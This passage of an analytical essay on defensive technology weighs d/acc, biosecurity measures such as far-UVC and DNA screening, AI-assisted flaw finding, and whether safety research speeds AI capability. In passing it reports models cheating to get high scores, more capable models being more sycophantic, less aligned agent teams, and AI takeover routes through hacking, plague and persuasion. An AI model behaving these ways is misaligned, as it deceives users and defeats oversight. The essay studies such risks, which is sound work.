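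Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, makes a similar criticism of Bostrom's remedy. *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (Toner, 2025) argues that preventing catastrophic misuse of AI by concentrating power on a massive scale would not be a success. Toner accepts that an invention might be so destructive that only total surveillance could contain it, but thinks humanity would probably be doomed in that case anyway. She expects inventions whose danger depends on how society handles them to be much more common, and total surveillance would be a terrible policy in worlds that contain only those.

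In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Buterin said his essay was popular partly because he took seriously both the fear that AI will kill everyone and the fear that an organisation powerful enough to prevent this will become a world dictatorship. He returned to this theme in *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026), which discusses "sanctuary technology", systems that provide safety without taking away people's freedom to act.

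#### What the criterion misses

The d/acc criterion and the net-risk test can give different results. Submarines carrying nuclear missiles clearly fail Buterin's conditions, because they are built to destroy and a central authority controls them, yet they may lower the risk of war. A funder who follows d/acc will therefore reject some technologies that would do good, which is tolerable if there are plenty of other good ones to fund.

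A technology that protects whoever holds it can also protect attackers. For example, a protective suit that anyone can buy also protects the person releasing the pathogen. This probably matters little if attackers already have suits and the public doesn't, but it matters more if fear of infecting themselves was holding attackers back. Meeting Buterin's conditions is good evidence that a technology lowers risk, but judging it also requires asking who lacks the protection now and what they would do with it.

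### When attackers have too large an advantage

Barnett and Scher doubt that d/acc can cope with weapons that are much easier to use than to defend against. They argue that defence alone could succeed only if protective technology arrived quickly and kept working as weapons rapidly improved. They think counting on this would be reckless.

Spreading power also increases the number of possible attackers. If each attack independently has a 99% chance of being stopped, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. When one success could be catastrophic, a defence that stops nearly every attack can still be inadequate if there are many attackers.

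Voluntary defence has another weakness under Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. It may never cover every point, because some people can't afford a protective device or don't want one. If the danger spreads from person to person, these gaps may harm everyone else too.

Buterin himself describes another way decentralised defence could fail. If every AI system improves at the same exponential rate, he told 80,000 Hours, the ratios of power between them stay the same. If growth is faster than exponential, a small lead keeps widening, and defences that work against a rival twice as strong may be useless against one a thousand times as strong. Whoever makes a sudden breakthrough might then take over before anyone can respond.

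#### Buterin's answer

Buterin found the criticism from people who work on AI safety most compelling. They argued that AGI might be only three years away, and superintelligence another three years after that. If so, there isn't time to build all the defences, and people also have to slow down the dangerous technology. Buterin accepts that his 2023 essay had no specific strategy for slowing it down, and he offers two.

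He would start with legal liability for harm. He prefers to put it on the users of AI systems, because they decide what the systems do, but he would extend it to the companies that build and deploy them, which have more money to pay for damage. He also suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and causes a catastrophe. That would give hospitals, laboratories and power companies a strong reason to secure their systems, and fill some of the gaps in voluntary defence.

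If liability isn't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI hardware could contain a chip that stops the hardware from running unless it receives three signatures every week from different major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The signatures would work for all devices or none, so nobody could shut down a rival's machines and keep their own running.

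This is a substantial concession, because three organisations could halt most of the world's advanced computing, and d/acc exists largely to avoid concentrating that kind of power. Buterin limits the danger by excluding consumer devices and making it technically difficult to exempt a favoured country or army. These limits make the power harder to use selectively, but any one of the three bodies could still stop everything by refusing to sign, or threaten to refuse unless it got something else it wanted.

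Buterin regards both measures as stopgaps. He thinks that in about five years laptops will probably be able to do whatever supercomputers can do today, and controls on industrial hardware will then no longer contain those capabilities. By then, people would need strong defences against the main ways an AI might take over: hacking computers, releasing a plague, and persuading people to trust it or to distrust one another.

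Buterin's answer therefore works if good defences are possible but arrive late. It doesn't work for a weapon with no feasible defence, because that weapon would have to stay out of everyone's hands indefinitely. He accepts that efforts to hold technology back can succeed for a while, as nuclear non-proliferation has so far, but says they "cannot work forever".

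## Which technologies pass the test in biology and cybersecurity?

A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, while vaccine makers need months, even in an emergency, to test, manufacture and distribute a new vaccine. Partly because of this difference, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, suggests that speeding up defence may be enough in cybersecurity. In parts of biology, where attackers seem to have the advantage and defences spread slowly, it thinks governments probably also have to limit access to dangerous tools and materials.

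### What biological defences teach an attacker

Research on a biological defence can help attackers when defence and attack require the same knowledge of pathogens. The table ranks seven technologies, starting with the one an attacker would learn least from.

| Technology | What an attacker could learn from it | Main limit on the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Protective equipment | Almost nothing | People must have it and wear it |
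| Far-UVC light | Very little | Lamps must be in place before an outbreak |
| Pathogen-agnostic sequencing | Roughly what the system can detect | A warning doesn't stop an outbreak |
| DNA synthesis screening | What the screeners look for, if this leaks | One careless supplier can undo it |
| RNA vaccine platforms | Relatively little | The vaccines need very cold storage |
| Viral-vector vaccine platforms | Skills for engineering viruses | Some people are already immune to the vector |
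| Transmissible vaccines | How to make an engineered virus spread | Nobody can recall the vaccine after release |

The ranking covers capability spillover only. A respirator that stays in a warehouse teaches attackers nothing, but it doesn't protect anyone either.

Respirators pass the test most clearly because they filter the air no matter which pathogen is in it, and designing a better one takes knowledge of materials and faces, not viruses. IFP suggests that governments could monitor early versions of new AI models for dangerous biological capabilities and build up protective equipment only once those capabilities appear, which avoids paying for a stockpile too early. But if the warning comes three months before an attack and factories need six months to fill the orders, much of the equipment will arrive too late.

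### Far-UVC light

Hospitals have long used ultraviolet light to disinfect air, but the usual wavelength, 254 nanometres, can injure skin and eyes. Installers therefore aim the lamps at the upper part of the room and rely on air currents to carry germs through the beam. Far-UVC has a shorter wavelength, typically 222 nanometres. *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics* explains that it inactivates many pathogens but hardly penetrates living cells in the skin and eyes, so the lamps can shine on the air people are breathing.

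#### Does it prevent infections?

Far-UVC has performed well in laboratory tests. In 2022, researchers used it to cut airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber by 98.4%. Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC*, whose author works at the nonprofit Blueprint Biosecurity, compares this to replacing all the air in the room 184 times an hour. American health authorities recommend at least five air changes an hour in workplaces.

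Far-UVC's advantage over older lamps may be small in a well-ventilated room. Memic, Cadnum and Donskey (2025), in *Efficacy of an upper room ultraviolet-C (UV-C) technology versus far UV-C*, released a virus that infects only bacteria into a room with six air changes an hour. Two far-UVC devices and an upper-room lamp were about equally good at removing the virus.

There is much less evidence about infections in people. In *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026) studied 635 residents of 12 Danish care homes over six months. One home had lamps in its common rooms, another had them in both common rooms and bedrooms, and the other ten carried on as usual.

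| | Hospital-treated infections per 10,000 resident-days | Rate compared with usual care, adjusted for age (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual care, ten homes | 86.2 | – |
| Lamps in common rooms, one home | 10.4 | 0.12 (0.04–0.34) |
| Lamps in common rooms and bedrooms, one home | 59.1 | 0.69 (0.23–2.07) |

An 88% reduction in the first home would be extraordinary, but the home with more lamps did much worse. That suggests something besides the lamps explains much of the difference. Staff in the first home cleaned the common rooms every day, which only one of the ten comparison homes did. The researchers did not randomly assign homes to groups, and their count included urinary infections, which often come from bacteria a person already carries. At least one author is affiliated with UV Medico, which makes the lamps. Kristensen and colleagues call the results preliminary and recommend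 a randomised trial.

Randomised trials of other ways to clean the air have been disappointing. In a trial in Australian care homes, residents had 3.81 respiratory infections per zone in each six-week period with upper-room ultraviolet lamps on and 4.17 with them off (ASCP, *Germicidal UV Lights In Common Areas Of Long-Term Elder Care Facilities*, 2025). That difference of about 9% was too small to rule out chance. A secondary analysis, which the researchers chose after seeing the data, pooled all the periods and found 0.32 fewer infections a week. *How ultraviolet light could reduce respiratory infection in aged care* (Shoubridge and Rogers, 2026) describes the same trial as showing a significant reduction. The main comparison deserves more weight, because researchers who try many analyses are likely to find a favourable result by chance.

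A British trial compared 48 nursing homes that received air purifiers with 47 that did not. The researchers found no evidence that the purifiers reduced winter respiratory infections, according to CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?* Michael Klompas, a Harvard medical researcher quoted by Facilities Dive, says the data on air cleaning so far show "a limited impact on preventing infections".

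These results should lower expectations for far-UVC, though not to zero. The Australian lamps covered only common areas, and residents can also infect each other in bedrooms or through shared staff. The Danish result for lamps in bedrooms is too uncertain to show whether covering more of the building helps. A better test would give some homes real lamps and others identical-looking fakes. ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists one such trial, *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)*, as completed. It used ordinary fluorescent lights as the placebo.

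#### Is it safe?

Short-term studies of 222-nanometre light are reassuring about skin and eyes. American industrial hygienists used to recommend no more than 23 millijoules per square centimetre over eight hours. *Efficacy of continuous UV-C222 exposure of Candida auris, methicillin-resistant Staphylococcus aureus* reports that the hygienists have raised the limit to 160 for eyes and 479 for skin. The Danish researchers kept to the old limit, so brighter installations could clean the air faster in places that accept the new limits.

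Ultraviolet light can also worsen indoor air quality by producing ozone, which irritates the lungs and reacts with other chemicals in the air to form fine particles. Narouei, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of germicidal far-UVC on ozone and particulate matter*, tested for both in a small conference room with only 1.3 air changes an hour. Kristensen and colleagues detected no ozone in preliminary measurements, but were concerned enough to plan a fuller study in occupied homes. Poorly ventilated rooms need the most attention because ozone can build up in them and the people there have the most to gain from cleaner air.

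#### What does it cost?

In *Contra Binder on far-UVC and filtration*, Kaufman compares far-UVC with air filters. He measures both in equivalent air changes, the amount of clean air that would remove germs at the same rate. He estimates that a $500 lamp in a 30-square-metre room costs $53 over five years for each equivalent air change per hour. The cheapest filter costs the same at full speed, but is so loud that people may unplug it. Running it at half speed makes it quieter but doubles the cost to $106.

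The lamp does better in larger rooms because its light travels further before hitting a wall. For a room eight times as large, Kaufman puts the lamp at $230 and the quieter filter at $848. His figure for the lamp seems to leave out its gradual dimming, which he counted for the smaller room. Including it gives about $270, still less than a third of the filter's cost.

These estimates come from a computer model and use the median across 25 bacteria and viruses. In the small room, the rate for individual species ranges from 0.4 to 44 equivalent air changes an hour, so the same lamp could work very well against one pathogen and hardly at all against another. Filters also remove smoke and pollen, which light can't do. At $500, the lamp would cost a Nigerian worker on the minimum wage about nine months' pay, by one commenter's estimate.

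*Cost–benefit analysis of far-UVC lamps for reducing indoor infection transmission* (Matysik, Christian and colleagues, 2026) models lamps in restaurants, offices and waiting rooms. For Germany, it estimates benefits of 10 to 110 times the cost in a normal winter and 1,000 to 9,000 times in a severe pandemic. The Swiss estimates are higher. If the lamps prevented only a tenth as many infections as modelled, they would just break even at the lowest German estimate for a normal winter. The pandemic ratios also have to be multiplied by the chance of a pandemic during the lamps' lifetime. If that chance is 1%, a ratio of 1,000 adds about 10 to the expected benefit-cost ratio.

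#### Could cleaner air stop a pandemic?

*Air safety to combat global catastrophic biorisks* estimates that installing ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps on a massive scale would reduce the spread of a measles-like pathogen by 68%. If each infected person would otherwise infect 15 others, that number falls to 4.8, and the outbreak still grows quickly. If each would otherwise infect 2.5 others, the same reduction leaves 0.8, and the outbreak dies out. Clean air might stop a moderately contagious virus without other measures, but it would only slow the most contagious ones.

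Far-UVC remains a good candidate despite the weak trial evidence. If it prevents few infections, the main loss will be money, provided that ozone is kept under control. *Are far-UVC interventions overhyped?* advises funders not to commit to one wavelength, since conventional ultraviolet is cheaper and has a longer record. This is sensible because a pandemic defence needs clean air, regardless of which device provides it.

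### Sequencing and DNA screening

Most diagnostic tests detect a particular pathogen chosen in advance. Pathogen-agnostic sequencing, also called metagenomic sequencing, reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage, so analysts can spot an unfamiliar sequence that is becoming more common. One project in the Institute for Progress's *The Launch Sequence* would generate the data AI needs to do this reliably.

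Suppose infections double every four days, and doctors would notice an outbreak once 1 person in 100 was infected. Sequencing that detected the outbreak at 1 in 1,000 would give about 13 days' extra warning, because infections take 3.3 doublings to grow tenfold. If analysts could detect a pathogen ten times rarer by sequencing ten times as much material, they would gain another 13 days. Each extra 13 days of warning would therefore cost about ten times as much as the 13 days before. Falling sequencing costs help a great deal, but early detection will remain much cheaper for slow outbreaks than for fast ones.

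Thirteen days of warning is long enough to hand out respirators already in local stores, but not to develop a vaccine. Spending on detection alone could therefore achieve much less than spending on both detection and equipment.

An attacker might use the system to check whether a pathogen would go undetected. This is harder when the system reads everything than when it checks only for a fixed list of pathogens. Operators might still need to limit access, for instance by sharing results about outbreaks without letting anyone test their own samples.

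#### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories can order DNA online from companies that make it. To screen an order, the company compares it with sequences from known dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. IFP recommends making sure that suppliers do both, as the White House called for in its AI Action Plan.

Screening depends on the cooperation of the companies it applies to. If nine out of ten suppliers screen perfectly, an attacker who chooses a supplier at random will probably fail, but one who knows which supplier doesn't screen will succeed every time. Getting the last few suppliers to screen may therefore reduce risk more than making screening slightly more accurate at the others.

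False alarms are also a problem. If one order in a million is malicious and the software wrongly flags one harmless order in a thousand, staff must check about 1,000 harmless orders for every malicious one. They can do those checks much more quickly if they know the customers.

Sandberg argues that screening must go beyond comparing orders with a list of known pathogens. He adds that benchtop machines that make DNA will need new safeguards, since their users don't have to order DNA from a company. Better screening also carries some risk, because software that recognises unfamiliar threats has to represent what makes a sequence dangerous, which would be useful to an attacker. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the software on secure servers and telling customers only whether an order needs review.

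### Choosing a vaccine platform

A vaccine platform is a method for making different vaccines by changing one component. RNA platforms deliver genetic instructions that the body uses to make a harmless part of the pathogen, while viral-vector platforms use a modified virus to carry the instructions. Developers can adapt either platform to a new disease faster than they could design a vaccine from scratch.

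The biosecurity researchers Jonas Sandbrink and Gregory Koblentz argue that vaccine platforms carry different risks of misuse, and they are most concerned about viral vectors. People who are already immune to the carrier virus may clear it before it delivers the vaccine, so developers look for ways around that immunity. Some of what they learn could help someone trying to make a dangerous virus. The work also trains more people to engineer viruses. Developing RNA vaccines provides much less of this knowledge and training.

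Choosing a vaccine platform is therefore a way to practise differential technological development within a field that almost everyone considers defensive. A funder might get the same vaccine from RNA as from a viral vector, with much less capability spillover. Sandbrink and Koblentz also suggest making viral vectors safer by starting from viruses that don't cause disease in humans, or by avoiding existing immunity without changing the virus's genes.

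Gene therapy research weakens this argument somewhat. Scientists do more work on viral vectors for gene therapy than for vaccines, so many of the same skills would spread even if every vaccine developer switched to RNA. The switch would still limit knowledge that only vaccine research was likely to produce. To estimate the benefit, a funder would have to ask which discoveries gene therapy researchers would make anyway, and how soon.

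RNA vaccines aren't better than viral-vector vaccines in every respect, because they don't protect people equally well everywhere. Imperial College London's *Advancing RNA vaccines for global biosecurity* explains that RNA vaccines contain no live virus and are quick to adapt and cheap to produce at scale. But RNA is fragile, and the vaccines have to stay at ultra-low temperatures until shortly before use. If a country has enough freezers for only half its population, a viral-vector vaccine that reaches everyone might prevent more deaths. Making RNA vaccines easier to store would remove much of the viral-vector vaccine's advantage without increasing the number of people who can engineer viruses.

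Large funders can influence the choice of platform. CEPI (2024), which has invested up to $3.1 billion in vaccine projects, accepts responsibility for ensuring that its investments don't cause an epidemic through an accident or misuse. A funder applying that principle to platforms would compare their spillover, as well as their speed and cost, before funding them.

#### Vaccines that spread by themselves

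A transmissible vaccine is an engineered virus that spreads between animals and makes them immune. It could protect wild animals that vets can't catch, and prevent some diseases from crossing into humans. In 1999 the Spanish veterinarian José Manuel Sánchez-Vizcaíno led a trial of one on a small island off Spain's eastern coast. National Geographic's *The controversial quest to make a contagious vaccine* describes it as the only field trial of such a vaccine.

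A transmissible vaccine is useful because it spreads, but that also makes it dangerous. Its makers have to learn how to keep an engineered virus spreading, and they can't control where it goes once it spreads. Sandbrink told National Geographic that even if scientists released the vaccine only among animals, pieces of its genetic material "might find their way back into humans". He had raised such objections earlier in *Safety and security concerns regarding transmissible vaccines* (Sandbrink, Watson and colleagues, 2021).

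Supporters of the research accept that the concerns are serious. *Developing transmissible vaccines for animal infections* (2024) proposes commitments on how scientists should design the vaccines and involve the people affected, to make it more likely that the benefits outweigh the risks. These commitments bind only the scientists who sign up to them, so they don't stop somebody else from using published methods to make a harmful virus spread.

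There are safer substitutes. A transferable vaccine spreads from a treated animal to others that come into contact with it, for example when they lick a gel off its fur, but no further. Jorge Osorio, a vaccine researcher at the University of Wisconsin, says in Technology Networks' *Transmissible and Transferable Vaccines* that he prefers to work with transferable vaccines because of the risks of transmissible ones. Sandberg suggests delivery methods that don't use a virus, or changes that the virus can't pass on when it reproduces.

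A transferable vaccine would probably protect fewer animals than a transmissible one for each animal that vets treat. That is a real drawback, particularly if the disease also threatens humans. But if vets discover a problem, they can stop treating animals and the vaccine will disappear. A transmissible vaccine could be justified only if it prevented a much greater danger than any substitute could and its makers could be very confident about how it would evolve.

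Sandberg describes research on another form of biological containment, in which organisms have a different genetic code that would prevent them from exchanging genes with natural ones. This could make a laboratory leak less harmful. But if the altered organisms also had an advantage over natural competitors, a leak might be worse than before, so researchers have to make sure the organisms have no such advantage.

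### Who finds a software flaw first?

A software flaw is a mistake that lets someone make a program do things its owner didn't intend. Finding one takes the same skill whether the finder then writes a fix or writes code to exploit it. This makes it hard to build an AI system that helps defenders find flaws without also helping attackers find them.

IFP expects AI to advance fastest in fields where knowledge is easy to put into a form AI can process, solutions are quick to check, and people can deploy the results rapidly. Software meets all three conditions, because an AI system can read the code, test whether a fix works and help distribute it over the internet. Attackers benefit from these conditions too, and IFP warns that no law of computer science or economics guarantees that defence will keep pace with offence.

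The table uses invented numbers to show why timing matters. Attackers and defenders use the same AI model to look for a flaw, and whoever has the model finds it on the first day. Defenders take 10 days to write and publish a fix. Attackers without the model would need another 30 days to work out the flaw by studying the fix.

| System | Time to install the fix | Days exposed if both sides get the model at once | Days exposed if defenders get it 90 days earlier |
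|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser | 2 days | 12 | 0 |
| Hospital scanner | 90 days | 100 | 60 |
| Device that nobody can update | Never | Permanently | Permanently, from day 40 |

The head start protects the browser completely, because its users install the fix before attackers understand the flaw. It helps the hospital less, because attackers have worked out the flaw by day 40 and the hospital doesn't install the fix until day 100. The hospital would also be completely protected if it installed fixes within 30 days.

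Publishing the fix makes things worse for the device that nobody can update, because attackers can study the fix to find the flaw instead of waiting until they get the model on day 90. Its maker might therefore do better to warn owners privately and help them replace the device before publishing anything.

The 2017 WannaCry attack shows why it is important to install security fixes promptly. The US National Security Agency had reportedly exploited a flaw in Windows for years without telling Microsoft. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, and in April somebody published the agency's tools. In May the WannaCry worm used the flaw to spread around the world through computers that lacked the fix, including many in British hospitals. The case also shows that giving defenders early access helps only if they use it for defense, since the agency found the flaw first but chose to exploit it instead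 of having it fixed.

Finding a flaw helps defenders most before anyone relies on the system. Mythos found the attack on HAWK early enough for NIST to consider it before recommending the scheme. Replacing HAWK would take much more work if millions of devices already used it. When a system is already in use, withholding its name, as the three US agencies did in December, can give operators time to act, as long as someone tells them privately what to fix.

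#### How many defenders should get early access?

If an AI company gives a powerful model only to a few large software firms, the maintainers of small but widely used programs won't be able to use it to check their own code. If it gives the model to everyone who maintains important software, the model is more likely to leak. If each organisation has a 0.1% chance of leaking the model, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with 50 organisations and about 63% with 1,000.

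The company could reduce this problem by running the model itself and sending each maintainer a report of the flaws in its own software. A leaked report would then expose one program rather than the thousands a leaked model could expose. The maintainers would still need enough time and staff to fix the flaws. IFP's *The Launch Sequence* includes a proposal, Operation Patchlight, for using advanced AI to give defenders an advantage. Paying for the fixes might contribute as much to that goal as improving the search for flaws.

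### Code with fewer flaws to find

Finding and fixing flaws one at a time may not help much until few are left. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker has a 20% chance of finding each one. The attacker is almost certain to find at least one. If defenders fix 90 of them, the attacker still has an 89% chance of finding at least one of the rest. That chance falls to 20% only when a single flaw remains. The remaining flaws are like the gaps along the border in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model.

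Memory-safe code removes a whole class of flaws. In older languages such as C, a programming mistake can let a program read or overwrite memory it shouldn't, and attackers can use this to steal data or take control. Languages such as Rust prevent most of these mistakes automatically. The Great Refactor, another project in *The Launch Sequence*, would use AI to secure important open-source code against such attacks on a large scale.

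Using AI to rewrite old code in memory-safe languages gives attackers very little, since knowing that a program is memory-safe doesn't help anyone break into it. However, the rewrite can introduce new mistakes, and memory safety doesn't stop an employee from giving away a password. The AI also has to be a good programmer, so accelerating this work might advance general AI capabilities. That effect is probably small if the project uses models that companies are building anyway, but larger if it pays for new ones.

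#### Mathematical proof

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise description of what it should do. For example, the description might require that a bank transfer never creates money. If the proof is correct, no sequence of inputs from an attacker can make the program break that rule.

Publishing a proof that a program meets its specification does little harm, because an attacker can read the whole proof without finding a way round it. Attackers can still exploit whatever the proof leaves out. For example, programmers might forget to require that only an account's owner can authorise a transfer, or the computer's hardware might not behave as the proof assumes. AI could help find these gaps, but people still have to decide what the program is supposed to do.

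In August 2025, IFP judged that verifying the software in all critical infrastructure would be "horrifically expensive", but that AI models able to work with much more code at once might suddenly make it affordable. It therefore recommended measuring progress and preparing to act, rather than paying for the work too early. AI is advancing fast enough that the cost estimate may already be out of date, which makes measuring progress especially important.

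The preparations include changing how governments buy software. IFP predicts that slow procurement will delay the rewriting of code in critical infrastructure even after AI can do the work. Officials could start fixing procurement now because it doesn't require any advance in AI, and the changes would also help with ordinary security updates.

### Does biology need limits that cybersecurity doesn't?

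IFP's contrast is most convincing for a fast pandemic. If 100 people are infected and the number doubles every three days, 100 million will have been infected within about two months. IFP notes that even the fastest vaccine development in history, under Operation Warp Speed, took nine months. Even if someone designed a perfect vaccine on the first day, it would still need to be tested and produced. In such a pandemic, preventing someone from obtaining the pathogen does far more good than speeding up the response by a week.

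A biological defence can work quickly if people deploy it in advance. A far-UVC lamp already on the ceiling can start inactivating airborne pathogens as soon as an infected person enters the room. A DNA supplier can update its screening software as quickly as a browser company can update a browser. The slow part is installing enough lamps, or persuading enough suppliers to screen, before there is an obvious emergency.

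Cyber defence can also be slow. The hospital scanner in the example took three months to get a fix that browser users had in two days, and some industrial equipment may take years. An attack on such equipment could spread across a country much faster than engineers could replace it. IFP's argument is therefore strongest for software that updates automatically, and weaker for hospitals and power grids, where a successful attack could do the most harm.

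Even a strategy built around defence may need to restrict access to a model, because giving it to defenders first means withholding it from others. These restrictions can often be temporary. Once defenders have fixed the flaws and most users have installed the fixes, releasing the model adds much less danger, although attackers might still use it on unpatched systems. A company could base the release date on the share of important systems with the fixes installed, rather than on a fixed number of days.

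Restrictions would usually have to last longer in biology than in cybersecurity, because human immune systems can't be updated as quickly as software. Limits on dangerous DNA would need to remain until protective equipment, clean air and fast vaccines together could contain whatever an attacker might make with it. For the most contagious pathogens, that could take decades, and the limits would have to keep working as machines for making DNA became cheaper.

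## Does AI safety research advance safety more than capability?

AI safety research is harder to separate from the hazard than work on respirators is, because the systems researchers try to make safe are themselves the hazard. An attacker learns almost nothing from a better respirator, but a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it better at nearly everything else, including building its successor.

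AI safety research lowers total risk only if it passes the break-even test, which requires an estimate of how much sooner the research makes the hazard arrive. Researchers have mostly tried to measure how much a piece of work improves safety relative to general capability (how well a model does at ordinary tasks), which is easier.

### The safety-capability balance

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) uses the term "capabilities externalities" for capability gains that AI safety research produces as a side effect. Truthfulness is one of its examples. A researcher can raise a model's truthfulness score by training it to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the information, or by increasing its knowledge. The second method also makes the model more capable.

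Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to measure both the safety goal and something that tracks general capability, such as accuracy on a standard test. A method passes if it improves the balance between the two. More cautious researchers can look for methods that leave capability roughly unchanged. Hendrycks and Mazeika show that this is possible for anomaly detection, which means noticing inputs unlike anything in the training data. More accurate image classifiers tend to detect anomalies better, but some methods improve detection without improving accuracy.

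Some researchers object that they have to advance capability to study the dangers of advanced systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected problems don't require this, and that safety researchers can wait for others to advance capability. This is good advice for a university group, but less useful to a company that thinks it has to build new models to study the most dangerous behaviour.

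The cautious version of the standard is better, since a good ratio can still leave the world less prepared. But neither version accounts for what other people will do with the idea, because testing a trained model only measures how the method changed that model.

### How the Safetywashing study worked

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* whether AI safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) measure anything other than capability. If they don't, a company can train a bigger model and advertise its higher safety scores as safety progress.

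1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering mathematics, medicine, logic and common sense, and put every benchmark on the same scale.
2. They found the weighted sum of the 12 scores along which the models differed most. This one number, the capability score, accounted for about 71% of the variation.
3. They ranked the models by capability score and again by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order, and −100% means the reverse order.

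Ren and colleagues call a correlation below 40% low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising stronger AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
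| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, also used in research on supervision | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against another model | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not guessing from stereotypes when the answer is unclear | −37.3% |
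| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |

More capable models were better at recognising moral considerations, but they often didn't behave better. For example, they were more sycophantic towards users.

Small differences in a benchmark's design had a large effect on its correlation with general capability. BBQ also has questions where the context supplies the answer, and on those the correlation was 76.8%, because they mostly test reading. Ren and colleagues note that Google DeepMind had reported scores on these questions as a safety measure, even though BBQ's creators included them only for comparison.

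Calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, shows why this happens. Suppose one model is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time, while another is 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, is 0.24 for the first and 0.09 for the second because it also rewards accuracy. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a 20.1% correlation.

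### What a correlation leaves open

A safety property that rises with capability may still matter. If more capable models make fewer dangerous mistakes when they control machinery, the people working nearby are safer. The correlation only suggests that this kind of safety will improve anyway, so a funder should ask what extra research would add.

A safety test can have a low correlation with capability and still be a bad test, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. If someone graded it by tossing coins, the results would have no correlation with capability but would be worthless.

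The study also compared different models rather than testing what a given method does. A high correlation on TruthfulQA shows that capability can raise safety scores. It doesn't show that every method for raising the score works by raising capability. Anomaly detection, for example, tends to improve with accuracy, yet researchers found ways to improve one without the other. The correlation also doesn't show that safety research speeds up capability research, which is the concern about spillover.

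With only 26 models, a measured correlation of 40% is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0 to 70%. The real uncertainty is larger because some of the models came from the same family. Benchmarks near the 40% dividing line could therefore belong on either side of it, but chance wouldn't easily explain the gap between ETHICS and Sycophancy.

### Newer models

The figures are for models such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, which are far behind the frontier, and their signs could have changed since. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, has said that frontier models become more aligned with each generation, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026). Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human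 extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

Even if Leike is right, capability may not be the cause of better alignment, because developers also improve their alignment training from one generation to the next. More effective systems also aren't always more aligned, since Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents.

Better scores may also mean that the tests are missing something. When Anthropic investigated cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, it concluded that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour involved, which will help with that behaviour but not with others that nobody has thought to test for.

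### Did RLHF bring the chatbot boom forward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's ratings, is the best-known case of alignment research with commercial value. Hendrycks and Mazeika were wary of it because users prefer smarter models, so training a model to please users partly means training it to be smarter.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano defends his work on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. He thinks the simplest plausible strategies for alignment have people evaluate what AI systems do, and that researchers had to try the basic version of this approach before they could find out where it fails and build something better. But he rejects the idea that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment, and he wants alignment researchers to address real alignment problems.

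A commenter on the post criticizes him over ChatGPT, arguing that RLHF was roughly the only difference between it and the earlier GPT-3, and so accounted for most of its success. The commenter estimates that ChatGPT did as much for capability research as an investment of about $10 billion, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation.

One reply is that RLHF made little difference to profits, because developers could have got nearly the same result by training models to imitate good answers and patching the obvious problems. The other is that somebody else would have developed it. According to another contribution to the discussion, John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, already specialised in reinforcement learning and would probably have arrived at RLHF or something equally good. If nobody had adopted RLHF, the most likely reason would be that cruder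 methods worked just as well.

Both replies are plausible, and either would make the acceleration small. But the second also reduces the safety benefit of Christiano's work, because if Schulman would have developed RLHF a year later, alignment researchers gained only one extra year with it. The same contributor also questions how much the early start achieved, since most of the research that built on RLHF didn't work well with GPT-3.

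The $10 billion is hard to convert into time because the answer depends on how much the field would otherwise have spent. It equals about six months of spending at $20 billion a year, but less than three weeks at $200 billion a year. A race matters more than a single payment because it can raise spending in every later year. The commenter's case therefore depends mostly on whether Google and Microsoft would have started racing soon anyway, which nobody in the exchange settles.

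Defenders of early release sometimes argue that withholding a technique makes its eventual impact more sudden. If models were already capable but awkward to use, the public would underestimate them until somebody found the missing technique. This argument works only if people use the warning from early release to prepare.

In lectures presented in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano argues that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. Penalising the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. He thinks that no available fix is reliable yet and that developers should probably slow down now. His criticism suggests that RLHF research has so far delivered its commercial benefits more fully than its safety benefits. It doesn't prove that the early research was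 a mistake, because it covers training methods in general.

### Should interpretability researchers publish?

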